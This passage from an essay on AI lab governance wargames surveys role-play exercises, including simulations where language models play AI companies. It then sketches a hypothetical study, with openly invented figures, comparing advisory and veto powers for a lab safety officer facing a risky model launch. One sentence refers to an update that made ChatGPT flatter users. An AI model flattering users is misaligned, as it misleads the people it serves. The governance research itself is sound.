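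Language models have begun to take part in these exercises too. Contrary Sim's *Contrary Research Retreat* describes a role-play in which five human teams submit their decisions privately and an AI game master works out the consequences, without dice. The leading company, *OpenBrain*, is scored on its lead in capability, its revenue, its freedom from regulation and its ability to keep talented people. Its briefing lists the safety team as a weakness, under the heading "alignment debt", because the team is raising concerns that the company isn't addressing.

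A player who wants high scores has no direct reason to listen to that team. The indirect reasons are that researchers may leave for a competitor that promises to be more responsible, and a bad headline may bring new laws. This is a fairly realistic model of how an executive might weigh a warning when nobody measures safety itself. Adding a fifth score for safety would change the players' behaviour, but it would mean assuming that the company can measure safety as easily as revenue, when the officer's main difficulty is that it can't.

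In another simulation, language models play the companies as well. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. They compete for computing power, capital and influence in one-year turns, and a jury evaluates their behaviour and updates the world. Each company is again a single player, but one copy of a model could easily play the chief executive and another the safety officer, and a researcher could run hundreds of games overnight. It is much less certain whether the results would apply to people. A model has no career to protect, and it may play an executive the way people write about executives, or the way its developer trained it to behave.

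| Exercise | Who plays a company | How safety comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | One team, usually of two or three people | The team can spend actions and research on it |
| AI 2027 exercise | The leadership and a safety team | A role whose success depends on the facilitator |
| The Endgame | One team | Only if the players raise it |
| RAND's exercises for officials | Nobody | A crisis that the government has to handle |
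| Contrary Sim | One team | A weakness listed in the company's briefing |
| Simulation played by language models | One model | A jury evaluates the company's behaviour |

No published exercise seems to have included a named safety officer and recorded what happened to the officer's warnings. The AI 2027 exercise has a safety officer but no record of what happened to the warnings, while Intelligence Rising partly records what happened to warnings but has no such officer.

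### An illustration: the same launch with two kinds of officer

A fairly simple study could fill this gap. The design below is an illustration. Nobody has run it, and all the numbers are invented.

Five people play a lab's chief executive, head of research, head of product, safety officer and a board member, who sits in another room. The lab is due to launch a model in a week, and its policy forbids releasing any model that gives beginners meaningful help with a biological weapon. Only the safety officer has the results of the last test, in which some of the ten biologists who tried the model thought it gave that kind of help. Repeating the test properly would take three weeks. Only the chief executive knows that each week of delay would cost $50 million and that a competitor plans to launch in ten days.

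Each group plays two launches in random order, one of a dangerous model and one of a harmless one. Six of the ten biologists are worried about the dangerous model and four about the harmless one, so the officer has a useful clue but can't be sure. The players don't learn which model was dangerous until the end. The harmless model is necessary because otherwise an officer who objected to every launch would get a perfect score.

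The researcher randomly assigns each group one of two rules. In half the groups, the officer only advises, and the chief executive decides whether to launch and sends the board member a note about the decision. In the other half, the officer can veto the launch, but the board member can overrule the veto. Everything else stays the same. In every group, the chief executive sets the officer's bonus at the end, which imitates a reporting line. A smaller bonus won't feel like losing a job, but the possibility gives the officer some reason to be agreeable.

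The final decision alone would reveal little about why a group launched, so the researcher should also record:

- how dangerous the officer privately thinks the model is, before and after the discussion
- the exact words of the warning, and what each of the others believes the officer recommended
- whether the officer objects formally, and whether they later withdraw the objection
- what the board member learns, and from whom

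The second item would detect a misunderstanding like the one that may have preceded OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT flatter users. The third would detect a reversal like Thiokol's.

The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose groups with an advisory officer would hold back the dangerous model 40% of the time, and groups with a veto 70% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, the researcher would need about 42 groups of each kind, or 84 groups and 420 players in total. That is about twice as many sessions as the facilitators of Intelligence Rising ran in four years, though the study's sessions could be much shorter.

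The results might look like this:

| | Advisory power (42 groups) | Veto (42 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Held back the dangerous model | 17 | 29 |
| Held back the harmless model | 8 | 19 |

Here the veto stopped 12 more dangerous launches, but it also delayed 11 more harmless ones. Groups with a veto were more cautious but about equally good at telling the two models apart. The 23 additional delays cost $150 million each, or $3.45 billion in total, which is about $290 million for each dangerous launch prevented. The veto would be worthwhile if a dangerous launch did more harm than that on average, as a release that helped someone build a biological weapon surely could.

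If the veto instead stopped 12 more dangerous launches and no additional harmless ones, that would suggest that chief executives had been overriding the better-founded warnings in particular. The argument for giving officers a veto would then be much stronger, because the veto would improve safety without stopping any more harmless launches.

The two kinds of group might also behave alike, and the private records could then help explain why. Chief executives may have accepted nearly every warning, in which case advice was enough. Or officers with a veto may have privately thought the model was dangerous but let it launch after half an hour of argument. The launch figures could be identical in both cases, but in the second the lab would need to protect its officer better, since the officer wouldn't use a stronger power either.

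The researcher could measure the effect of competitive pressure by removing the competitor from half the sessions under each rule. The existing 84 groups would be enough to detect a similarly large overall effect of competition. Finding out whether a veto matters more when a competitor is close would take about four times as many groups, because it requires comparing two uncertain differences. Language models could play the first few hundred sessions cheaply to reveal flaws in the rules before the researcher pays 420 people to play.

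The players should include people who have made launch decisions in fields such as medicine or aviation, not only people who already worry about AI. Even experienced players would know that nobody could get hurt, so officers might object more readily than they would at work, and chief executives might take risks more readily. The difference between the two rules is more reliable than either group's overall rate, because both groups know equally well that they are playing.

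A lab could also play the scenario once with its own executives, using its actual policy. The session might reveal that they disagree about who can stop a launch. Anthropic, for instance, could use an afternoon of role-play to find out what the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive each expect to happen if they can't agree. One session couldn't show whether vetoes work in general.
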